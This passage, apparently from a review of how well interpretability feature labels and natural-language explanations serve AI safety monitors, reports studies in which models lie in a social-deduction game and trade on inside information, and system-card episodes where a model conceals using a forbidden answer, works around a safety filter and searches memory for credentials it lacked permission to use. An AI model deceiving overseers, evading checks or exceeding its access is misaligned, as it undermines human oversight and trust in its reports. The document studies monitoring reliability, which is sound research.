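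This problem is worse for rare subjects than for McCann's main example. Most texts of any length contain a plural noun. If a feature labelled "plural nouns" responded only to plural nouns in algebra, the judge would wrongly expect many of the random texts to activate it, and the score would fall. Random texts rarely involve deception or sabotage, so they would rarely reveal that a label such as "deception" or "sabotage" is too broad.

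McCann proposes a discrimination score that compares each feature with the features most similar to it. The judge reads the label and two texts, one that activates only the labeled feature and one that activates only a similar feature. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge correctly picks the text that activates the labeled feature. With the label "deleting files", the judge could only guess between a text containing "rm" and one containing "os.remove", so the score would be about 50%. McCann has not run the test and estimates that it would cost about 32 times as much as detection.

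Another proposal, which takes less work, divides the detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to 0.009. This lowers the scores of true labels just because they are common, and a labeler could avoid the penalty by adding a serial number to each label.

### Scores that depend on the sample

A safety team with several features labeled "deception" might show the operator the one with the highest score. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that this choice could be mostly luck. They repeatedly labeled and scored about 250 features from each of two models, changing one part of the procedure each time.

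Detection was the most stable of the four scores they tested, and rewording the labels made little difference to it. But when they drew a new random sample of activating texts, lasting differences between features accounted for only 18% of the variation in detection scores in one model and 7% in the other. The ten highest-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another no more than chance would predict. The average score can still look stable. In the first model, it stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text.

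Averaging several samples would help. If a single sample has reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent samples has reliability

*kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

Van der Ben and colleagues consider 0.75 good. Reaching it would take about 14 samples for the first model and 40 for the second. Even then, the team would know only which features consistently score well, and a feature whose label is too broad can score well every time.

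### What a good score certifies

These results don't show that most labels are wrong. Paulo and colleagues picked a label about feminine pronouns without regard to its score, and it got 0.95 and 0.88 on their two main tests. They also found that labels written by language models scored about as well as a human's. In Karne's experiment, the selected features responded to 93% of reworded English sentences at layer 53, so their labels described more than particular wordings. Heap and colleagues, like Korznikov and colleagues, present their results as criticism of the tests, not as proof that SAEs fail.

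A detection score can also be too harsh, because some features are easier to describe by what they make the model write. Paulo and colleagues found one that scored only 0.6 on detection but caused the model to produce words about reputation. Their intervention score measures this kind of effect by changing the feature's activation while the model writes:

average of [log *P*(label | text with the change) − log *P*(label | text without it)]

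Here *P* is the probability another language model gives the label after reading the text. If the change makes the label eight times as likely, the score is log 8, or about 2.1. Features from trained SAEs scored higher than features from untrained ones, and real labels scored higher than labels assigned at random.

Some causal tests don't make that distinction. Korznikov and colleagues used one that edits a single fact, such as which country Paris is in, while trying to leave related facts unchanged. Their SAEs with nearly random decoder directions scored 0.73, and fully trained ones scored 0.72.

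Each test leaves an operator with a different gap:

| Test | What a good score shows | What the operator still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Detection with random texts | The label fits most texts that activate the feature, and few others | How many cases of what the label names the feature misses |
| Close counterexamples | The label excludes similar texts that don't activate the feature | Whether this holds for kinds of text nobody tried, such as other languages |
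| Texts written from the label | The feature responds to examples a language model thinks of | Whether real cases look like those examples |
| Discrimination | The label separates the feature from its closest neighbors | Whether other features respond to cases this one misses |
| Intervention | Changing the feature pushes the model's writing toward the label | Whether the feature is active when the model behaves that way unprompted |

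An operator deciding whether to skip a transcript on which the "deception" signal did not fire needs to know the signal's recall on similar transcripts. Measuring that recall requires transcripts that other evidence has shown to be deceptive. If the feature responded to all 59 of 59 such transcripts chosen at random, the team could be 95% confident that its recall was at least 95%, because a feature with lower recall would respond to all 59 less than one time in 20 (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). A language model can easily read 59 transcripts, but somebody first has to establish that the agent in each one was lying.

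## Experts checking the labels of 16,384 features

When one language model writes a feature's label and another scores it, a mistake that both tend to make can go unnoticed. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a program that lets people check the results. They asked three interpretability researchers with one to three years of experience to use it on an SAE with 16,384 features, trained on one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B. Each researcher spent about two hours judging features.

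The program holds 20 activating texts for each feature, three labels written by different language models, and three automatic scores for each label. It also shows where the labels agree. To do this, it splits the labels into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings, and computes

consensus = ⅓ × the sum over all groups of [(*n* − 1)/2 × *w*]

Here *n* is the number of models that contributed phrases to a group, and *w* is the total weight of the phrases in that group. Each model has a total weight of 1, split among its phrases. If all three labels are "missing", the consensus is 1. If two are "missing" and the third is "legal citations", the consensus is ⅓. The three models may still agree on something false, because they can share biases.

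### Three stages and five verdicts

In the first stage, the experts compared pairs of similar features. One feature activated on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another activated only on "state". The first seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state", which is an arbitrary boundary. Both labels were accurate, so their scores would not have revealed the problem.

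In the second stage, the experts judged whether a feature's labels matched its activating texts. Features whose labels didn't match went to a third stage, where the experts either decided what had gone wrong or changed their minds and accepted the labels.

| Verdict | Meaning | What is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | The features |
| Well explained | The labels capture what the texts have in common | Nothing |
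| Missed syntax | The labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared word ending | The label writer |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic or tone | The label writer |
| Noisy activation | The texts have no coherent pattern in common | The feature |

### From about 100 judgments to 16,384

The experts reached final verdicts on 88, 85 and 106 features by hand, in each case less than 0.7% of the total. A classifier trained on each expert's judgments supplied the rest. The table gives the number of verdicts reached by hand, followed by the total after the classifier finished.

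| Verdict | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | 26 → 57 | 16 → 18 | 14 → 42 |
| Well explained | 41 → 8,403 | 40 → 7,567 | 61 → 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | 3 → 70 | 6 → 1,187 | 4 → 820 |
| Missed context | 2 → 731 | 3 → 243 | 2 → 590 |
| Noisy activation | 16 → 7,123 | 20 → 7,369 | 25 → 7,613 |

By this count, 45% to 51% of the features were well explained. Of the failures, 84% to 90% came from the features rather than from the models that labeled them. Kim and colleagues conclude that retraining the SAE would help more than improving those models' instructions.

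The totals are much less certain than the hand judgments. In the second and third stages, the classifier used 11 numbers for each feature, which summarized the automatic scores, the consensus and the feature's activations. It didn't read the texts or the labels. Beyond the first hundred or so features, the verdicts therefore depended partly on the same scores the experts were supposed to be checking. The rarest verdicts had the weakest basis. Expert 1 made two judgments of "missed context", and the classifier expanded them to 731.

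The share of well-explained features may also reflect the program's default threshold. In the second stage, the program automatically rejected features whose average score fell below this threshold. The researchers had chosen the default to split the features roughly evenly. The experts could change it, but it may have moved all three results closer to one half.

The experts took 45 to 56 seconds per feature in the second stage, so one person would need more than 200 hours to check all 16,384 by hand. But if a monitor displayed only 30 features, an expert could check them all the same way in less than half an hour.

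Even a careful check of this kind gives little evidence about recall. A feature labelled "deleting files" could pass even if it responds only to "rm". Expert 3 wanted to type in new sentences and see whether a feature responded, which would help expose this problem.

### What the scores missed

To measure the quality of the verdicts, one of the researchers spent about eight hours deciding the correct verdict for each of the 233 features that at least one expert had judged by hand. Claude Opus 4.8 judged them too, and the researcher consulted its reasoning. The results are in macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the five verdicts so that rare verdicts count as much as common ones.

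| Source of the verdicts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| A rule using scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert and a classifier | 0.37–0.41 |
| Two experts pooled | 0.50–0.54 |
| Three experts pooled | 0.62 |

The rule accepted 58% of the noisy features as well explained and correctly identified only 10% as noisy. The experts and their classifiers identified 67% to 87%. However, they accepted only 55% to 75% of the well-explained features, compared with 84% for the rule. A safety team would probably prefer the experts' errors, because rejecting a good signal leaves the team with one fewer, while accepting an incoherent signal with a convincing label could mislead every operator who reads the label.

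Automatic scores sometimes match human judgments more closely than this. *From Input to Output* (2026) tested a different automatic score on 40 features. It matched one annotator's pass-or-fail decisions on 38 features and the other's on 37. The annotators rated how plausible an interpretation was, which is an easier standard to meet than correctness.

Pooling the three experts' results raised the score to 0.62, mostly because it replaced classifiers' verdicts with hand verdicts. The experts' hand verdicts scored 0.60 to 0.65 on their own, while the classifiers' verdicts scored 0.23 to 0.29. Each expert's result mixed the two kinds, but the pooled result had a hand verdict for every feature in the test, since the test included only features that someone had judged by hand. Replacing the classifiers' verdicts produced a net gain of 158 correct verdicts, and majority voting added nine. For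 the other 16,151 features, every verdict still came from an automatic process.

### Reading the label before the evidence

The case study also gives some evidence of how experts respond to labels. Experts 1 and 3 read the activating texts first, formed a guess, and then looked at the phrases the models agreed on. Expert 2 read these suggested phrases first.

For one feature, the suggestion was "missing". Expert 2 looked for this idea in the texts, found few matches and rejected the labels. In the third stage, the expert looked more closely, noticed that the texts expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and changed the verdict to "well explained". Expert 2 reversed two other rejections in the same way. Kim and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information received, and report that the other two experts did not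 show it.

In these cases, anchoring made the expert reject good labels. It could also make someone accept a bad label because they see a pattern that isn't there, which would be worse for a monitor. The study had little chance of detecting that error, because features accepted in the second stage never reached the third.

Suggestions could also be useful after a first look at the evidence. Expert 1 found no pattern in one feature's texts and tried the suggestion "careful examination of records". The expert reread the texts, found several that didn't fit, and rejected the labels.

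A sample of three people is too small to establish that reading order caused the difference. If order had no effect and one of the three happened to make these reversals, there would still be a one-in-three chance that it was the person who read the suggestions first. Expert 2 was also the most experienced and the only one who consulted the automatic scores. Expert 2's hand verdicts were the most accurate, at 0.65, so any anchoring did not visibly lower the quality of that expert's work.

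*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that experts can anchor on a machine's output. It reanalyzes the pathologists' estimates of tumor cell percentages and models each final estimate as a weighted average of the pathologist's earlier, unaided estimate and the AI's. The AI's estimate had nearly as much weight as the pathologist's own, and its weight increased under time pressure. More experienced pathologists relied on it less.

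The AI improved the experts' estimates overall. But an expert who correctly estimated 20% tumor cells and then saw a wrong AI estimate of 60% would end up at about 40%. That could matter because one common DNA test requires at least 25%. The experiment concerned numbers rather than labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers anchored on labels suggested by a language model, but it left open whether experts would be less susceptible.

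Kim and colleagues recommend that programs make people examine the evidence before they see the suggested descriptions. Their own program doesn't do this. In the first stage, it shows the highest-scoring label above the activating texts. In the second, the texts come first, but users can skip ahead, as Expert 2 did.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project to annotate text in several languages, reveals a model's labels only after annotators have made their own judgments. The labels were still useful, since they drew attention to examples that people had overlooked. Whether this order improves people's judgment is less clear. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, points out that even a randomized comparison of showing labels before and after people judge would not show that reduced anchoring caused any benefit, because people who judge first also put in more effort.

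Showing evidence first suits the people who check labels before a monitor goes into use. It is less practical for operators, who would have to read every transcript before seeing the signal meant to help them choose which ones to read.

### When experts write the labels

If people recognize bad labels better than automatic scores do, they might also write better ones. In a 2026 report, Parkhamchuk and Payne asked interpretability experts to label features of the smaller model Gemma-2-2B. The experts used Neuronpedia to browse activations, test their own sentences, and see how changing a feature's activation affected the model's writing. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared the experts' labels for 27 features with those from EleutherAI's standard automatic method and from an AI agent with similar tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automatic labels and judged all three sets.

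| Score | Human experts | AI agent | Standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The human labels did only slightly better than guessing (50%) on detection and fuzzing, and had the best average score for just one feature. But they almost tied on the embedding score, which converts the label and the texts into lists of numbers and measures whether the activating texts are closer to the label than the other texts are. This score doesn't use a language model as judge, so the human labels' disadvantage appeared mainly when a language model had to read and apply them.

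One example suggests that the judge was at fault. The standard method's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human label also covered "thus far" and "to date", but scored only 59%. Any text that fits the shorter label also fits the longer one, and the two extra phrases should be rare in random texts, so a judge that applied both labels correctly should have given them similar scores.

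The human label for another feature described it as predicting a next word related to applications. This label scored 55%, compared with 85.5% for one that described the input. Detection tests penalize labels about the next word even when they are correct.

Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human labels better because they cover unusual cases and effects on the model's output. But they judged the labels by their own criteria, and the near tie on the embedding score only weakly supports their view. Paulo and colleagues found that embedding scores agree with human ratings less than detection scores do, with a rank correlation of only 0.32. A label too complicated for a language model to apply might also confuse an operator in a hurry.

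Labels written by people do not always score poorly. In Paulo and colleagues' study, human labels scored about as well as Llama 3.1 70B's on detection and higher on simulation (0.36 versus 0.29). The most likely explanation for the different results is that the tests penalize detailed labels and labels that describe a feature's output, whoever writes them. The AI agent's behavior fits this explanation. As the researchers revised its instructions, its labels came to resemble the standard method's, and it once reworded a label 45 times to try to gain a 2% improvement without investigating the feature further.

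Other studies found that people and language models apply machine-written labels in much the same way. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the task given to the judge, GPT-5-mini, and agreed with it on 97.3% of predictions. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), the pooled answers of five medical experts correctly predicted whether features would activate on 27 of 30 passages, although the researchers had drawn those features from the 60 with the highest scores. Neither study included labels written by human experts. Asking people to apply expert-written and machine-written labels to the same texts would show whether Parkhamchuk and Payne's low scores came from the labels or the judge.

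Expert labels can be wrong. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested a model component that published research had called a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. On 150 texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

The features themselves may also limit how well any label can score. All three methods in Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison did worse on features that respond to a wide variety of words than on those that respond mainly to one word. EleutherAI's *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* similarly points out that scores based on labels mix the quality of the label with how interpretable the feature is.

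A feature without an obvious pattern in its activating texts is not necessarily noise. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are easier to describe by what they make the model write. If the same were true of the SAE in Kim and colleagues' study, it would have about 2,500 such features, a third of the number that were noisy according to each expert's results. The program showed the experts only the texts that activate a feature, so they could easily have mistaken such a feature for noise.

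## Features labelled as deception in models that lie

An expert can confirm that every text that activates a feature concerns deception and still not know whether the feature activates when a model lies. One way to find out is to give a model a reason to lie and record whether the feature activates. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) did this with a party game. The study tested labels but involved no human operators.

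### A game in which lying wins

The researchers adapted Secret Hitler, a game in which players hide which of two parties they belong to. The players are three Liberals, one Fascist and a Fascist Leader. In each round, they nominate a candidate for president, give speeches and vote. The Fascists win as soon as the group elects their leader, and the Liberals win if ten rounds pass without that happening.

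The model joins the game late, with a prompt that contains the rules, a made-up record of the first five rounds, and its role as the Fascist Leader. In round six, three players nominate it. Two players then ask whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist, and one warns that silence will count as an admission. The model has to write the next speech.

The model would probably lose the election if it told the truth, and it faces no penalty for lying. The rules forbid deception in speeches, but nobody can check what a player claims, and the incoming president can pardon any violation. The prompt also opens with an instruction to play "ruthlessly to win".

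All 38 models lied at least once, as did all six models that played a non-political version about snails and slugs. Some models planned the lie openly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, reasoned that the system couldn't verify its claim and that calling itself a Liberal was the most effective strategy.

Lying at least once is an easy threshold to meet. The researchers ran between 2 and 30 trials per model, and a model that lies one time in ten has a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30. Leading models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lied every time, but Grok 3 lied in only two trials out of ten. DeLeeuw and colleagues also acknowledge that a prompt demanding ruthlessness can't show whether models lie unprompted. These problems seriously limit what we can learn about honesty from the game, but they matter less for testing a deception signal, which mainly requires some clear lies.

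### Silent features

The researchers examined the internals of far fewer models. For Google's Gemma 2, they used GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs, and searched its feature labels for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "manipulation".

Four of the features they found were labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts". All four stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions responded reliably. An operator watching only the first four features would have been wrongly reassured during most of the lies, like the operator who approved a transcript because the bar read 0.03.

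The secrecy feature may not be a better monitor. The game is full of secret roles and hidden agendas, so this feature might respond just as strongly when a player tells the truth. The researchers do not report its activations on honest speeches, so its false alarm rate is unknown. They also do not count how many lies each of the other features missed, so the recall of those features is unknown too. In one appendix, they describe "deception and betrayal" as "consistently flagged", but this may only mean that it kept appearing in their keyword searches.

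They also tried the features on examples from an earlier experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid its use of inside information from its managers. Most of the features were inactive on these examples too. But in this test Gemma was processing a lie that another model had written, which may not produce the same activations as telling a lie itself.

### Steering and the banana feature

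If a feature helps produce lies, switching it off should make the model more honest. Researchers can test this by steering, which means changing a feature's activation while the model writes. DeLeeuw and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B with a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. The tool let them set each feature from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1 (as strong as possible). They tried more than 100 features related to deception, lying, concealment and identity.

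Llama was the leader of the Slugs but kept claiming to be a Snail, whether the feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to −1 or +1. Suppressing a feature labeled "bananas and banana-related concepts" did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the tool could change what the model wrote.

There were three exceptions:

- Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but left the text badly incoherent.
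- Maximizing "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions, although that label has nothing to do with honesty.
- Maximizing "people falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie in response to prompts that otherwise got honest answers.

The last of these is the best evidence that any of the deception labels described something connected with lying. But it is one success among more than a hundred attempts, and the paper gives no count of how often it worked.

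The banana comparison is also less fair than it looks. Suppressing the banana feature counts as a success if the topic disappears from the text, but suppressing a deception feature counts only if the model replaces a false statement with a true one. Suppression could remove all of the feature's influence over talk of deception without changing "I am a Snail", which doesn't mention deception. A closer comparison would have checked whether suppressing "tactical deception" stopped the model from discussing tactics.

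Steering may also have failed to stop the lies because Goodfire's SAE for this model covers only layer 50, and the model may have computed its answer in an earlier layer. Another possible reason is that several features have the same effect, so the others still produce the lie when one is suppressed. The researchers noticed that steering sometimes changed how the model lied without stopping it.

### Text about deception and the act of deceiving

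The labels on the features that stayed inactive when the models lied may have correctly described something other than lying, such as mentions of deception. These can appear in honest text and are absent from most lies.

| | Mentions deception | Doesn't mention deception |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker is deceiving someone | The Fascist Leader: "Lying is illegal here, so believe me when I say I'm a Liberal" | The Slug Leader: "I am a Snail" |
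| The speaker is not deceiving anyone | A newspaper's report of a fraud trial | A Snail: "I am a Snail" |

The two sentences on the right are identical, but one is a lie because of a role the game assigned several pages earlier. A language model that labels features from short excerpts would receive only "I am a Snail", which is not enough to determine whether the sentence is a lie.

If a feature responded to lies, its excerpts would look like ordinary claims, and the labeling model might label it "statements about oneself". A researcher who searched the labels for "deception" would miss it and instead find features whose excerpts openly discuss deception, such as passages from novels about betrayal or articles that accuse politicians of lying. Those labels could easily pass a detection test, because the judge in that test also reads only the excerpts.

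On this account, the label "deception and betrayal" is misleading for an operator, though reasonable for a reader of Neuronpedia. The fact that four such features stayed inactive shows only that a keyword search did not find a feature for lying, and Gemma may still have one.

The game's prompt fits this account poorly. It mentions deception repeatedly and includes a law against it, so a feature that responds to any talk of deception should have activated there. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't say whether they measured activations on the prompt, the speech or both. If they included the prompt, the features must respond to something narrower than the subject of deception, and the labels were too broad even as descriptions of text.

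### Insider trading without labels

The same team then worked without the labels. They recombined phrases from Scheurer and colleagues' experiment into 149 prompts that invited a model to trade on inside information. They sorted the responses of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into those that executed a trade, those that found a trade but did not execute it, and the rest. They counted the rest, which were the majority, as refusals.

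Next they plotted the activations of all the features together, with similar cases close to each other. Trades and refusals formed visibly separate clusters, both with an SAE for the 70-billion-parameter model and with another for an 8-billion-parameter version.

The clusters may not reflect the model's decision. The prompts differed in wording, and some wordings probably led to more trades than others. Activations that recorded nothing but the wording would then separate trades from refusals just as well. The features that differed most between the two groups had these labels:

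- "Quantity fields in structured data"
- "Securities market regulation"
- "Financial trading transactions"
- "Trade execution code patterns"

This looks like a list of topics and formats, though DeLeeuw and colleagues read it as a sign that the SAE captures patterns of ethical decision-making. A response that executes a trade has to specify a quantity and a transaction, so the features may simply have responded to that text.

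The result for the smaller model adds to the doubt, because the paper reports the distribution of responses only for the larger model. The smaller model's activations may have separated the larger model's trades from its refusals. If so, they can't have recorded the decision, because the smaller model didn't make it.

Executing a trade is not a lie, either. In the original scenario, the model's opportunity to lie came afterwards, when its boss asked whether it had used inside information. A plot with two clusters also doesn't give an error rate. With about 65,000 features and only 149 prompts, some features would differ between the groups by chance. A stronger test would choose the features using some of the prompts and count the errors on the others. It would also use prompts to which the model sometimes responds with a trade and sometimes with a refusal, so that the wording is the same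 in both groups.

### Knowing when a model is deceiving

An engineer can test a valve light by looking at the valve, but there may be nothing comparable to check a deception signal against. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently lack the examples they would need to test such a signal.

The three Google DeepMind authors are concerned with strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. Anyone who labels a transcript as deceptive in this sense is making a claim about what the model believed and wanted. People can often work out an animal's beliefs from its behavior because they know roughly what it wants, such as food or safety. A language model's aims are much less certain, and its apparent beliefs change with the prompt.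 In a plain conversation it also only writes, so it takes no separate action that might contradict its words.

It can be difficult to tell whether a model is deliberately hiding something or acting out of habit. Smith and colleagues discuss a model from another study that summarized loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavored groups in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. It may have been hiding its reasons, or it may have learned a habit of writing harshly about some people. Either would produce the same summaries, and it isn't clear whether a deception signal should respond to both.

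Role-play causes a different problem. In a widely used honesty test called MASK, one prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false assurance that the test was designed to elicit, but it seemed to be writing a scene, because it surrounded the dialogue with narration about its ramrod posture and steady voice. When the researchers asked Gemini to guess who had written prompts like this one, it often suggested an AI safety researcher, though they caution that the question itself may prompt that suspicion. They raise the same concern about role-play in the insider-trading scenario, which casts the model as a trading bot with an elaborate persona.

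A prompt can also change what a model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen under ordinary questioning, and the researchers concluded that the prompt had probably changed its belief about itself. If so, a test that counted "I am Qwen" as a lie would mislabel an honest mistake as deception.

The Secret Agenda avoids some of these problems. Its prompt states the model's role and aim, so a false speech is unlikely to be an error, and the reasoning of models like Gemini 2.5 Pro confirms that they chose to lie. The objection about role-play applies more strongly here, because the person who wrote the prompt also wrote the other players' lines and asked the model to win, so the speech fooled nobody. A feature that responded only to attempts to mislead the user would correctly have stayed inactive.

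Even if this justifies the features not activating, their labels are still misleading, because an operator who reads "deception and manipulation" has no way to know that lies told in character don't count.

Researchers could settle for detecting statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. Such statements are easier to produce, but someone still has to establish what the model believes and decide whether a character's lines count. Researchers could also use the model's written reasoning, labelling a transcript as deceptive when the model states that it plans to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models. However, every deceptive example would then contain a stated plan to deceive. A signal that detected only the stated plan would score perfectly on these examples but miss a model that deceived without writing its plan down.

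Agents that use tools leave better evidence, because their actions can contradict their reports. An operator can use a log of those actions to prove a report false, though not to settle whether the agent meant to mislead. The operator may care more about catching the false report than about the agent's intent.

### Lies that activations do separate

Other researchers have reported far better results by working directly with activations. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, used a measure called residual rank. Processing a text gives a table of activations with one row per token, and a standard technique breaks this table down into patterns of decreasing strength, σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The measure is the share of the total strength that lies outside the eight strongest patterns:

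residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …)

Residual rank is higher when the activations are more varied. Nyoma asked three small open models factual questions that they could answer correctly, then told them to play a character for whom the answer was different and asked again. The lie had a higher residual rank than the true answer for all 18 facts in one model, all 40 in another and all 34 in the third.

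In a further test, the models invented their own lies. One prompt described a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false, and a comparison prompt asked it to help a teammate. One model lied on 24 of 35 facts and another on 11. Every lie again had a higher residual rank than the true answer. Telling the models to hide their deception did not make it harder to detect.

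The main weakness is that the honest and dishonest answers followed different prompts. Residual rank tends to rise with length, and the role-play prompts were longer, so Nyoma repeated one experiment with the honest prompts padded to the same length. Lies had 1.49 times the residual rank of honest answers before the padding and still had 1.33 times after it. But the padding was just the word "Note:" repeated, which adds length without adding much of the variety that the measure responds to. Padding with an equally varied story about an honest character would have been a better control.

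The same objection applies to a probe in the study. After training on lies about geography, it perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all the lies came from one role-play template, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions, so Nyoma warns that the probe may have learned the template. In a harder test that changed both the model family and the way of prompting lies, a randomly chosen lie scored higher than a randomly chosen honest answer about 82% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. That is well below what an operator would need to skip the transcripts with low scores.

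Nyoma calls high residual rank a "conflict signature", on the theory that a lying model has to hold the truth and the falsehood at once. That name is also a label, and the formula has no term for conflict.

These results are compatible with the labeled features staying inactive when a model lies. A probe can combine thousands of numbers, and lying may leave a trace across many of them without activating any feature with "deception" in its label. *Rift* also weakens the steering-based argument against those features, because it suggests that a signal can help detect lying without being useful for controlling the model. Nyoma found a direction in the activations that separated lies from truth, but subtracting it from a lying model's activations did not produce a true answer in any of eight attempts.

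### Named features in Anthropic's safety reports

AI companies have begun to cite named features in system cards, the reports they publish about new models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, raised the concern that the model might behave well in safety tests because it could tell they were tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported that features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and responded to a set of emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail.

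Anthropic suppressed the features to test whether they affected behavior. In one scenario, the model could improve its results by training on user data marked "DO NOT USE", which it normally refused to do. When Anthropic suppressed the feature labelled "fake or suspicious content", the model used the data and wrote that it was violating the policy. Misconduct also rose on average across a large set of simulated scenarios, though the altered model still behaved about as well as earlier Claude models, or better.

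The company then ran a test that *The Secret Agenda* does not include. Without changing anything inside the model, it collected ten responses from an earlier version to each of 100 prompts that offered a chance to misbehave. Among the responses that did not mention being tested, the features predicted which were misaligned only slightly better than chance.

Suppressing this feature therefore changed the model's behavior, but the feature's activation predicted that behavior poorly, which is the reverse of what Nyoma found. So a successful steering experiment can't validate a label for use on a monitor. The experiment also doesn't prove that the feature represents awareness of being tested. Anthropic notes that the effect needn't involve any strategy, and that recognizing a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles.

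Anthropic was using named features to choose transcripts for people to read by April 2026, when it published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The company picked features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behavior and cheating on tasks by comparing activations on pairs of texts that differed in the concept. It sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged any in which a feature's peak activation reached the top 1% of a reference set. Claude models sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and staff reviewed the most worrying ones.

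To avoid confusing text about deception with acts of deception, Anthropic discarded groups in which a feature had activated because the model was reading about deception or writing fiction about it. This step relied on a language model reading the transcripts, so the feature's label only had to be good enough to start the search.

The best evidence for the labels comes from an episode whose facts are fairly clear. The model had been told not to read database records containing the answer to its task. It accidentally wrote too broad a search, and the answer appeared. It then submitted that answer without disclosing where it came from, and chose a margin of error that would look "tight but not implausibly tight". No worrying features were active during the search. Features for cheating activated once the answer was on the screen, and features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation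 activated while the model concealed what it had done. This timing fits the labels. But the model was also discussing how to avoid suspicion in its written reasoning at that moment, so the features may have responded to the discussion.

In another episode, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a forbidden setting into a script, so the model left a gap where the user could add it later. Features for secrecy and evasion activated, although the text mentioned neither. But a second tool, which describes activations in sentences, indicated that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. An operator who saw the word "concealment" would probably assume that the model also believed it was doing something wrong.

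While trying to complete a coding task, the model had searched a computer's memory for passwords and keys it was not supposed to have. Steering the model by suppressing a feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" made this less likely, but so did strengthening the feature. Suppressing it led the model to do the task by ordinary means, while strengthening it often led the model to declare the task unsafe and refuse to continue. A high reading on this signal could therefore come shortly before either misconduct or a refusal, and the label fits both.

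Changing a model's activations in any direction can disturb its behavior, so steering experiments need to test unrelated directions for comparison. Anthropic did this in a separate experiment on test awareness, where unrelated directions had smaller effects or no statistically significant effect. That experiment used directions calculated from pairs of prompts, so it does not validate the named SAE features.

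Anthropic presents the flagged episodes as case studies and as evidence that this kind of monitoring can be useful. The episodes show that it can find transcripts worth reading, but each was included because a feature activated, so the collection can't show how many such transcripts the monitoring misses.

Five months later, Anthropic used a different kind of label when it examined Claude Mythos 5.1. In that model's *System Card* (2026), the evidence from inside the network consists of sentences that another model wrote to describe the network's activations.

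## Sentences instead of labels: natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models that translates activations into English and back. A short feature label describes one entry in a fixed dictionary, so a safety team can test it before displaying it. An NLA writes a new paragraph for every activation. The paragraph can mention things nobody thought to look for, but the team can't test it in advance.

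### Training a description to rebuild an activation

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented the method for Anthropic's Claude models. They make two modified copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activation *h* from one layer at one token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, reads only that description and produces its own version of the activation, *ĥ*. Training adjusts both copies to minimize the average of

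‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

This resembles the first term of the SAE formula, with English text in place of the feature activations. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A pair that always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect pair would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

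The formula doesn't require the description to be readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore started by training both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model would be thinking about as it read a text, so the verbalizer learned to write plain English by imitating those guesses. They then penalized it for drifting too far from that style.

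### What auditors found with NLAs

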